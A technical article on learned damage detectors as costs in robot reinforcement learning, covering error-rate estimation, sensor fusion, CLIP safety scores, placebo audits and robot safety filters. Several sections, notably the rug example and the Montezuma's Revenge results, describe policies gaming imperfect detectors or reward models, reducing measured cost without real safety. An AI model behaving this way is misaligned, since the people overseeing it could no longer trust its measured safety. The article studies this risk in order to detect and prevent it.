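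Reviewers can check all 288 flagged episodes and a random tenth of the others, about 971. Each unflagged episode they review then counts as ten. Without this weighting, the estimated sensitivity would be far too high, because the sample contains every detected event but only about a tenth of the misses. If the reviewers find one miss, the estimate is 90 / (90 + 10), or 90%. If they find two, it is 82%, and if they find none, which happens about a third of the time, it is 100%.

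So 1,259 reviews give a good estimate of the false-alarm rate but a poor one of sensitivity. After finding one miss among 971 unflagged episodes, the team could not rule out a sensitivity as low as 66%. Finding three misses among 3,000 unflagged episodes would raise that lower limit only to 78%. If damage were ten times rarer, the team would need about ten times as many reviews for the same precision. The team could save some work by reviewing more of the episodes that scored just below the threshold, where misses are probably more common, and adjusting the weights accordingly.

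Staging breakages is an easier way to measure sensitivity. The correction still works when the test set contains far more damage than real training produces, because $s$ and $f$ are each measured within one class. *Causal Judge Evaluation* tested this by varying the share of positive cases among the human-labelled examples from 30% to 70%, while the share in the data to be estimated stayed at about 51%. The average bias stayed below 0.007. But this works only if staged breakages are as easy to detect as natural ones, and a glass broken under a microphone in a quiet laboratory may well be easier to detect.

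The reviewers make mistakes too. In *From Alarms to Probabilities*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a factory where four detectors listen for faults in refrigerator compressors. A reviewer checked 1,161 units, including 200 that the detectors had passed. Of the passed units that the reviewer could judge, he or she marked 13.3% as needing action. The researchers then gave the reviewer 50 difficult recordings of compressors whose true condition they knew, because they had put faults into some of them on purpose. Among the recordings the reviewer could decide on, he or she recognized 19 of 21 faulty units but only 8 of 19 good ones. After correcting for such errors with the same estimator, and assuming fewer mistakes on ordinary units, Feng and colleagues estimated that 4% to 10% of the passed units truly needed action.

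When damage is rare, far smaller reviewer errors would ruin the estimate. In the example of 10,000 episodes, suppose reviewers wrongly see damage in 1% of harmless unflagged episodes. This would add about 97 apparent misses to the 10 real ones, so the detector's sensitivity would appear to be 46% instead of 90%. Checking every apparent miss again would take little time and remove most of these errors. A team could also mix staged breakages and known harmless episodes into the reviewers' work to measure their error rate.

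### Either sensor or both

A team with two sensors can report damage when either one raises an alarm, which reduces misses, or only when both do, which reduces false alarms. If the errors are independent, the rates are simple to calculate. For two sensors that each have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.03 per episode:

| Rule | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | True damage permitted by an uncorrected budget of 5% | Precision if 1% of episodes are damaging |
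|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.90 | 0.030 | 2.3% | 23% |
| Either sensor | 0.99 | 0.059 | None; a harmless policy is over budget | 14% |
| Both sensors | 0.81 | 0.0009 | 6.1% | 90% |

Requiring both detectors to fire seems much better for rare damage, because the extra misses are easy to allow for in the budget. In practice the gain is smaller because sensors share some of their errors. Jian and colleagues compared their learned slip detector with two simple hand-designed ones, which had false-alarm rates of 21.7% per frame for pressure and 23.0% for vibration. If the errors of these two were independent, requiring both to fire would have produced a false-alarm rate of 5.0%, but the measured rate was 9.3%. The rule also missed so many true slips that its macro F1 was slightly lower than the vibration detector's alone. The learned network had a false-alarm rate of 1.3%.

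Agreement between detectors can add almost no information. In the compressor factory, the impact detector and a neural network that reads spectrograms often reacted to the same sudden bursts of vibration, including knocks from outside and corrupted recordings. When both flagged a unit, the reviewer confirmed the problem in 21.0% of cases, compared with 20.4% when only the impact detector did. A third detector, which looks for periodic noise, was right 40.0% of the time on its own and 85.7% of the time when the neural network agreed with it. Feng and colleagues conclude that agreement is informative when the detectors have different sources of error.

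For a kitchen robot, this favours pairing a microphone with a camera over pairing two vibration sensors. A slammed cupboard door can set off both vibration sensors, but it leaves no fragments for a camera to detect. Requiring detections from both sensors, though, makes sense only for damage that both can detect. A microphone will rarely register a slow spill, so a rule that requires both sound and video would miss most spills. A better arrangement might count broken glass only when the microphone and camera both detect it, use the camera alone for spills, and add to the cost if either rule detects damage. The team would then need a separate sensitivity and false-alarm rate for each kind of damage.

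## How detector errors change the trained policy

The corrected budget works only if the detector's error rates stay the same while the policy changes. Some errors, such as those from a crackling microphone cable, happen whatever the robot does. Others depend on how the robot moves or where it drops things, so training may teach it to behave in ways the detector misses.

### Random errors

Suppose a detector misses half of all breakages at random. The robot's movements don't affect the chance of a miss, so it can lower its measured cost only by breaking fewer things. The corrected budget accounts for both these misses and random false alarms.

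Random errors do slow learning, though. To discover that one grip breaks fewer glasses than another, the algorithm has to compare their average costs, and errors make those averages noisier. Compared with a perfect detector, the number of episodes needed grows by a factor of roughly

$$\frac{m(1-m)}{(s-f)^2\,p(1-p)}$$

where $p$ is the true damage rate, $m$ is the measured rate, and $s$ and $f$ are the sensitivity and false-alarm rate per episode. At a damage rate of 5%, the factor is 1.6 for a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. For one as accurate as the best model in *FailBench*, it is about 14. If damage falls to 0.5%, the factor for the better detector rises from 1.6 to about 6, so random errors matter more as the robot improves. The real slowdown may be smaller, since robot training has other sources of noise that even a perfect detector wouldn't remove.

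### Misses that a policy can learn

Misses are more dangerous when they depend on the robot's behaviour. For example, a robot might carry cups across a kitchen over either tiles or a rug, and drop one in 10% of episodes on each route. Its detector identifies drops by the sound of the crash, so it catches every drop on the tiles and none on the rug. At first the robot crosses the rug in only 5% of episodes. The detector's sensitivity is therefore 95%, and the measured drop rate is 9.5%, well over a budget of 5%.

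The robot could get within budget by learning to hold cups properly, or by crossing the rug, where the detector misses drops, in half of its episodes. With the second solution, the robot would still drop a cup in 10% of episodes, but the measured rate would be 5% and the multiplier would stop rising. The detector's sensitivity would have fallen to 50% without anybody changing the detector. Which solution the algorithm finds depends on which is easier to learn, and changing route is probably easier than improving a grip.

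No published experiment seems to show a robot learning to drop things where a damage detector will miss them, so this remains an argument rather than an experimental result. The same reasoning applies to other gaps in detection. A robot trained with a camera-based detector might learn to keep its arm between the camera and the glass, and one trained with a sound-based detector might learn movements whose motor noise drowns out a crack. The training algorithm can find such habits without information about how the detector works, because it reinforces whatever behaviour has a lower cost. This would be easy to test in a simulator with exact damage scores. A researcher could delete the cost of every drop in one part of the room and record whether the robot starts dropping more things there.

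False alarms can also depend on what the robot does. If a detector mistakes the clatter of pans for the sound of plates breaking, the robot may learn to avoid handling pans.

The closest evidence on failures that learned detectors miss comes from safety filters, which replace a policy's action when they predict a failure. Some filters use a world model, a neural network that predicts what the cameras would record after a given action, and a classifier that detects failures in those predictions. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car with two forbidden regions. In the world model's training data, the car enters only the first. When the model predicts what happens as the car drives into the second, the predicted car jumps to a safe place. A filter trained on such predictions treats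 the dangerous route as safe.

One remedy is to train several predictors and count a step as a failure if they disagree too much. The threshold is set using separate recordings so that a chosen share of familiar steps falls below it. This method measures disagreement about the step itself because the predicted outcome may look ordinary. A damage detector could have the same problem with a cup that rolls under a table, since the final image shows a tidy counter.

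A similar remedy for damage detectors would add a cost to unfamiliar episodes. This would catch some damage that the detector misses, but it would also create false alarms when the robot tried something new and harmless. It wouldn't catch drops on rugs if the detector's training data wrongly labelled many of them as harmless, because those drops would be familiar. *When World Models Lie* (2026) extends this line of work by estimating the world model's errors while the robot is running and planning for the worst case.

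### Deliberately wrong rewards

Researchers have studied mistaken rewards more directly than mistaken damage costs. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) trained a robot arm to reach a target position, giving it a positive reward only when it was close enough. In separate runs, they randomly turned negative rewards positive or positive rewards negative. The arm still learned the task when it lost a very large share of the positive rewards it had earned, but its performance fell sharply as the share of undeserved positive rewards increased.

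Their explanation is that an undeserved reward draws the robot back to a place where it hasn't achieved anything, while a withheld reward is less harmful because the robot can still learn from its other successes. This explanation fits systematic errors better than the random ones they tested. With random flips, every wrong position earns the same on average and the target still earns the most, so the harm in this experiment probably came from noise. An untrained arm is rarely at the target, so even a low flip rate could produce more false rewards than real ones.

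Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied errors that depend on behaviour in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*. They trained agents in three game-like environments, including the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Vision-language models provided extra rewards by scoring how closely a recording of the agent's play matched a written instruction. The models also gave high scores when the researchers created a mismatch by reversing the recording, negating the instruction, or cutting off part of a two-part task.

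In Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained with a reward model tended to repeat the easiest actions that earned a reward, such as moving in one direction, instead of the harder ones the task required. They often did worse than agents rewarded only for exploring. This is fairly similar to the rug example, because the agents learned behavior that the reward model scored wrongly.

Huang and colleagues also found that a reward model that gave undeserved rewards lowered the final score more than one that withheld deserved rewards. This is consistent with their mathematical analysis, in which undeserved rewards raise an upper limit on how much worse the trained policy can be than the best one, while withheld rewards leave that limit unchanged. A higher limit doesn't mean the policy must do worse, so the experiment is the stronger evidence.

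### From wrong rewards to wrong costs

A missed breakage acts like an undeserved reward, because the episode keeps the reward it should have lost. A false alarm acts like a withheld reward. If undeserved rewards do more harm than withheld ones, a team should set the detector's threshold low, accepting more false alarms to miss less damage. Lin, Baweja and Held made a similar choice when they gave a reward only if the robot's observation exactly matched the goal, which rules out undeserved rewards but withholds many deserved ones.

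The parallel is weaker for random errors because damage is rare. In the reaching task, most steps should have received no reward, so there were many chances to give one by mistake. A detector can miss damage only when damage occurs, so it has far fewer chances to make that error, and false alarms can easily outnumber misses.

A more important difference is that a robot in constrained training can avoid false alarms by doing nothing, since a motionless robot incurs no cost. In the reaching task, withheld rewards gave the arm no reason to stop, because stopping short of the target earned no positive reward either. Suppose that in constrained training a completed task earns a reward of 1, and the detector raises a false alarm, with a cost of 1, in 10% of harmless attempts. A harmless attempt that completes the task is then worth $1 - 0.1\lambda$ on average, so doing nothing is better once the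 multiplier $\lambda$ exceeds 10.

With a budget of 5%, the multiplier keeps rising until the robot sits out half of its episodes. If the robot never does any damage and a motionless robot never sets off the detector, the share of episodes it has to sit out is

$$1 - \frac{d}{f}$$

whenever the false-alarm rate $f$ exceeds the budget $d$. The *SAFE* detector could flag about 90% of harmless 20-second episodes if any single alarm counted, and the share would then be 94%.

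Correcting the budget to allow for the expected false alarms removes this pressure, but the corrected budget becomes too loose if the robot learns to cause fewer of them. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the corrected budget for a true damage rate of 5% is 14%. If the robot starts moving so quietly that false alarms stop, the same budget permits real damage in almost 16% of episodes. The team would have to remeasure the false-alarm rate during training and lower the budget as that rate falls.

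*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) shows in simulation how extra caution can stop a robot from finishing its task. The robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. A safety filter based on constrained reinforcement learning overrode any action whose estimated risk was above a threshold. Halving the threshold from 0.10 to 0.05 reduced the share of runs with a toppled block only from 28% to 22%, but raised the share of unfinished runs from 4% to 70%. The filter overrode actions while the robot was working, so the result doesn't directly measure how false alarms affect training.

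### Adding a CLIP score to constrained training

In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested a learned safety signal in simulated driving. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a written description. CLIP compared images of the car with descriptions of safe driving and of danger, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier".

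In constrained training, the score for matching the safe descriptions gave the car a small bonus reward at each step, and the average score for matching the dangerous ones slightly changed the multiplier's update. The collision cost still came from the simulator, so the study tested CLIP as an addition to an exact cost. A damage detector would have to replace that exact cost.

Tetteh and Fleming counted an episode as a catastrophe if its cost was more than four times the budget. The results varied widely between settings:

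| Setting | Training runs per method | Catastrophes without CLIP | Catastrophes with CLIP | 95% interval for the change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| MetaDrive Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| MetaDrive Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |
| Bullet Car-Reach | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% | −3.1 to +1.9 |

The Hard setting has the densest traffic and the largest map. In nine of its ten matched pairs of runs, the run with CLIP had fewer catastrophes, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. When Tetteh and Fleming trained a second set of policies with the same settings, the catastrophe rates differed from the first set by about 7 to 8 points. They could not explain why CLIP made results worse in the Easy setting.

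Some of the improvement may also come from cars that did very little. With CLIP, 28.6% of Hard episodes had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2% without it.

The change to the multiplier had almost no effect. On a separate racetrack task with a budget of 25, it tightened the budget by about 0.001. Giving the change more weight might not have helped much, because averaging the scores over a batch discards the order of events. If the average score rises linearly with the average cost, adding the score to the cost only changes the effective budget, as a known false-alarm rate does.

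On the same racetrack, none of CLIP's scores rose during the 40 steps before a collision. That lack of warning would be a serious fault in a live monitor but matters less for a training cost. A measure of CLIP's confidence did distinguish steps with contact from steps without it fairly well. It scored 0.78 to 0.82 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5, although the researchers fitted and tested it on the same images.

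A low cost can also be misleading, because a car on the racetrack could get one just by driving less. In 1,000 test episodes, no car completed even one of the track's seven stages. Across six groups of runs, average cost rose with distance travelled, with a correlation of 0.98, although two groups accounted for much of the correlation.

### What the score was measuring

In October 2026, a month after the driving study, *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) examined what the CLIP score responded to. A policy trained on a score can learn to change the score without becoming safer, so Tetteh and Fleming began with recordings from policies that had never received the score during training. In those recordings, the score can't have influenced the driving or the collisions.

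In 180 racetrack episodes with 130 isolated collisions, CLIP's confidence fell about 20 steps before contact, compared with collision-free moments from the same episodes. This fall looks like an early warning, because the confidence is normally higher when an image matches the safe descriptions better than the dangerous ones. The September study had looked for a rise.

The researchers then matched each moment before a collision with harmless moments when the car was in a similar position relative to the nearest obstacle. Different versions of the test matched distance, direction and estimated time to contact. Confidence fell by 0.131 to 0.153 with matching and 0.160 without it, so closeness to an obstacle explained little of the fall. The fall was also larger when the nearest obstacle was far away (1.37 standard deviations) than when it was near (0.34). A score that detected approaching obstacles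 should fall more when they are near, although the researchers didn't formally test the difference.

When Tetteh and Fleming negated the four safe descriptions, the score hardly changed, and its average correlation with the original score was 0.95 within episodes. Using descriptions of unrelated scenes reversed the effect. The original descriptions were all about a car, mostly on a track, and the score seems mainly to have measured how closely an image resembled that scene. A car about to crash has often already turned away from the track, so the score falls even if no obstacle is in view.

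The camera's position mattered too. On the racetrack, the fall appeared clearly only in the view from the car, while in another simulated task it appeared only in the two overhead views. A team that moved its camera could therefore lose the signal even if the robot's behaviour hadn't changed.

The last step was to train new policies in the Hard driving setting with placebos, signals that resemble the real score but don't depend on the current image. In this experiment, CLIP's confidence only scaled the bonus reward. One placebo held the confidence at 0.85, its average in earlier recordings. The other replayed confidence values from a different episode, so they varied realistically.

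| Signal that scaled the bonus reward | Training runs | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 10 | 28.1% |
| CLIP's confidence | 10 | 19.2% |
| Constant value | 15 | 17.6% |
| Replay from another episode | 15 | 21.0% |

The constant did about as well as the real score. They differed by 1.6 points (p = 0.71), a gap that chance alone would often produce. The experiment was too small to detect modest differences reliably, so the two may still differ. The difference between the constant and no bonus was clearer (p = 0.036), but its size is also uncertain.

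Still, the improvement in the driving study isn't evidence that the confidence score detected danger. The car may have improved because a nearly constant bonus rewarded it for every step it remained in the episode, which could favour cautious driving whatever the camera recorded. The formula in the September study multiplies the confidence score by another CLIP score that does vary from image to image. If the placebo runs used the same formula, a stricter placebo would hold that score constant as well.

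### A placebo for a damage detector

A robotics team could adapt this audit to a damage detector:

1. **Use recordings from other policies.** The team runs the detector on episodes from robots that never received its output, with damage labels from people.
2. **Match the controls.** For each real breakage, the team finds a harmless moment with the same object, a similar arm speed and a similarly loud noise. If the detector gives both moments the same score, it is probably responding to speed or loudness.
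3. **Change things that shouldn't matter.** The team moves the camera or microphone, replaces the tablecloth, or uses a glass of another brand, and checks whether the detector's error rates change.
4. **Train with a placebo.** One policy trains on the detector's real reports, another on reports replayed from unrelated episodes, and a third on task reward alone. People then count the breakages.

The replayed reports have the same average cost and the same clusters of alarms as the originals, but they contain no information about which movements break things. If a policy trained on them breaks as little as the one trained on real reports, the improvement probably came from general caution. The team should also compare how many tasks each policy completes, because a robot can reduce breakage by doing less.

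In the placebo run, replayed reports don't become rarer as the robot improves, so the multiplier could keep rising after it had levelled off in the real run. Copying the multiplier's values from the real run, a control the driving experiment didn't need, would keep the two runs comparable.

The placebo test takes too many training runs for most teams to do on a physical robot. The driving experiment used 50 runs and still couldn't separate the real score from the constant. Most teams would have to do the test in simulation, with artificial errors that match their detector's, and use the physical robot for the other three steps.

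The logged results also need checking. In nine racetrack runs, the CLIP bonus made up more than 99% of the recorded reward, so a rising reward curve showed almost nothing about how well the car drove.

### Learned safety signals on robots

There appears to be no published example of a robot's task policy trained on the output of a learned detector of real breakage or spilled liquid. The closest case is a safety filter by Nakamura and colleagues for spilled sweets, tested on a robot arm that had to pick up an open bag of Skittles. The training data consisted of 1,000 recordings of the robot moving at random, 150 of the bag being lifted without a spill, and 150 of spills. People labelled the images in which sweets had visibly spilled, and a classifier learned from those labels.

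The filter's backup policy then practised inside a world model, with the classifier judging the predicted results. It learned from a value $V$, which estimates the worst classifier score still to come if the robot acts as safely as it can:

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\Big\}$$

Here $z$ is the current situation, $z'$ is the predicted situation after action $a$, and $\ell$ is the classifier's score, which is negative for a spill. Because the formula keeps the lowest score rather than adding up costs over an episode, one false alarm can make an entire safe route look dangerous. A single miss matters less, since the spilled sweets stay on the table and the classifier can recognize them in later images.

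On the real robot, the researchers tested the filter with a policy that had learned a way of lifting the bag that often caused spills. The robot spilled sweets in 11 of 15 lifts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four, only one Skittle fell out. A better policy spilled once in 15 lifts both with and without the filter, so the filter didn't make the robot too cautious when it used that policy.

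This study is good evidence that a classifier of real spills can help train a useful policy, but sweets are far easier to see than water, and the classifier trained only the backup policy. The study doesn't report how often the classifier was wrong about spilled sweets, so we can't tell from the results how its errors affected training. The filter failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag. The researchers suspect the world model predicted the stiffer bags' movements badly, in which case a perfect spill classifier wouldn't have solved the problem.

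*SafeDojo* is closer to the constrained training described earlier, although its learned cost measures collisions. Its policy also trains inside a world model. A small network uses the current situation and the next eight planned movements to predict the chance of contact at each step. The cost of an episode is the average of its 16 highest predictions, with a budget of 0.2. On recordings not used in its training, the network scored a random contact step higher than a random harmless step 91% to 97% of the time, depending on the group of tasks.

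The resulting policy completed 53.25% of simulated tasks without a collision, against 45.00% for SafeVLA. In a second set of tasks with obstacles in new places, the two were nearly equal, at 49.62% and 49.50%. On one task, removing the learned cost reduced safe completions from 48% to 38%. The simulator counted actual collisions in these tests, so the policy can't have scored well merely by exploiting the network's mistakes. These results are the best evidence here that an imperfect learned cost can improve a robot policy, though a placebo cost would have made the comparison stronger.

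Averaging the predictions would work poorly for breakage. If the network were certain of contact at three of 16 steps and ruled it out at the rest, the cost would be 3/16, or 0.19, which is within budget. Brushing against a box for three steps may do no harm, but a glass can break in one. A cost for breakage would need to use the highest single prediction or count separate events, which would also make it more sensitive to false alarms.

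*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* tested whether vision-language models could supply the failure labels for training a filter. The researchers judged the models too unreliable and trained their filters on the simulator's exact distances instead. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, the most accurate of the eleven models on single images, caught 56.4% of failures and wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless images.

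Two of the other models caught no failures at all. A cost based on their answers would always be zero, so training would be the same as with task reward alone. This is an extreme form of the bias towards "success" found in *FailBench*. RoboBrain2.0-32B, by contrast, caught 85.6% of failures but also flagged 64.4% of harmless images. False alarms that frequent could easily teach a robot to stop moving.

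Even exact labels didn't produce a safe and capable robot. In one task, a filter that worked from camera images reduced collisions from 76% to 46% of episodes, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. When the filter received exact object positions instead, collisions stayed at 46% and success was 60%. The errors of a learned damage detector therefore may not explain every success lost when a team trains on it.

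In *TaRL*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained real robots with a reward learned from touch. For each task, a network learned from 40 successful and 40 failed demonstrations to estimate how far the task had progressed. The researchers then trained policies on a fixed set of 180 other recordings, using the network's estimates and a person's labels for success. The success rate for picking up a cube was 97% with the touch reward and 37% with the success labels alone. The improvement for inserting a peg was only 10 percentage points.

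This is strong evidence that a learned touch signal can help train a real robot. But the training was unusually tolerant of errors in the reward, because the policy learned from existing recordings and couldn't try new movements that might exploit them. A policy that keeps practising on the robot has many more chances to do so.

The network measures progress, not damage, and one of its design choices would be harmful in a damage detector. Before the touch data enters the network, a program divides each sequence by its largest value. This helps the reward work with different objects but removes information about the absolute force. A gentle grip and a crushing one can therefore give the network almost the same input if the pressure follows a similar pattern over time.
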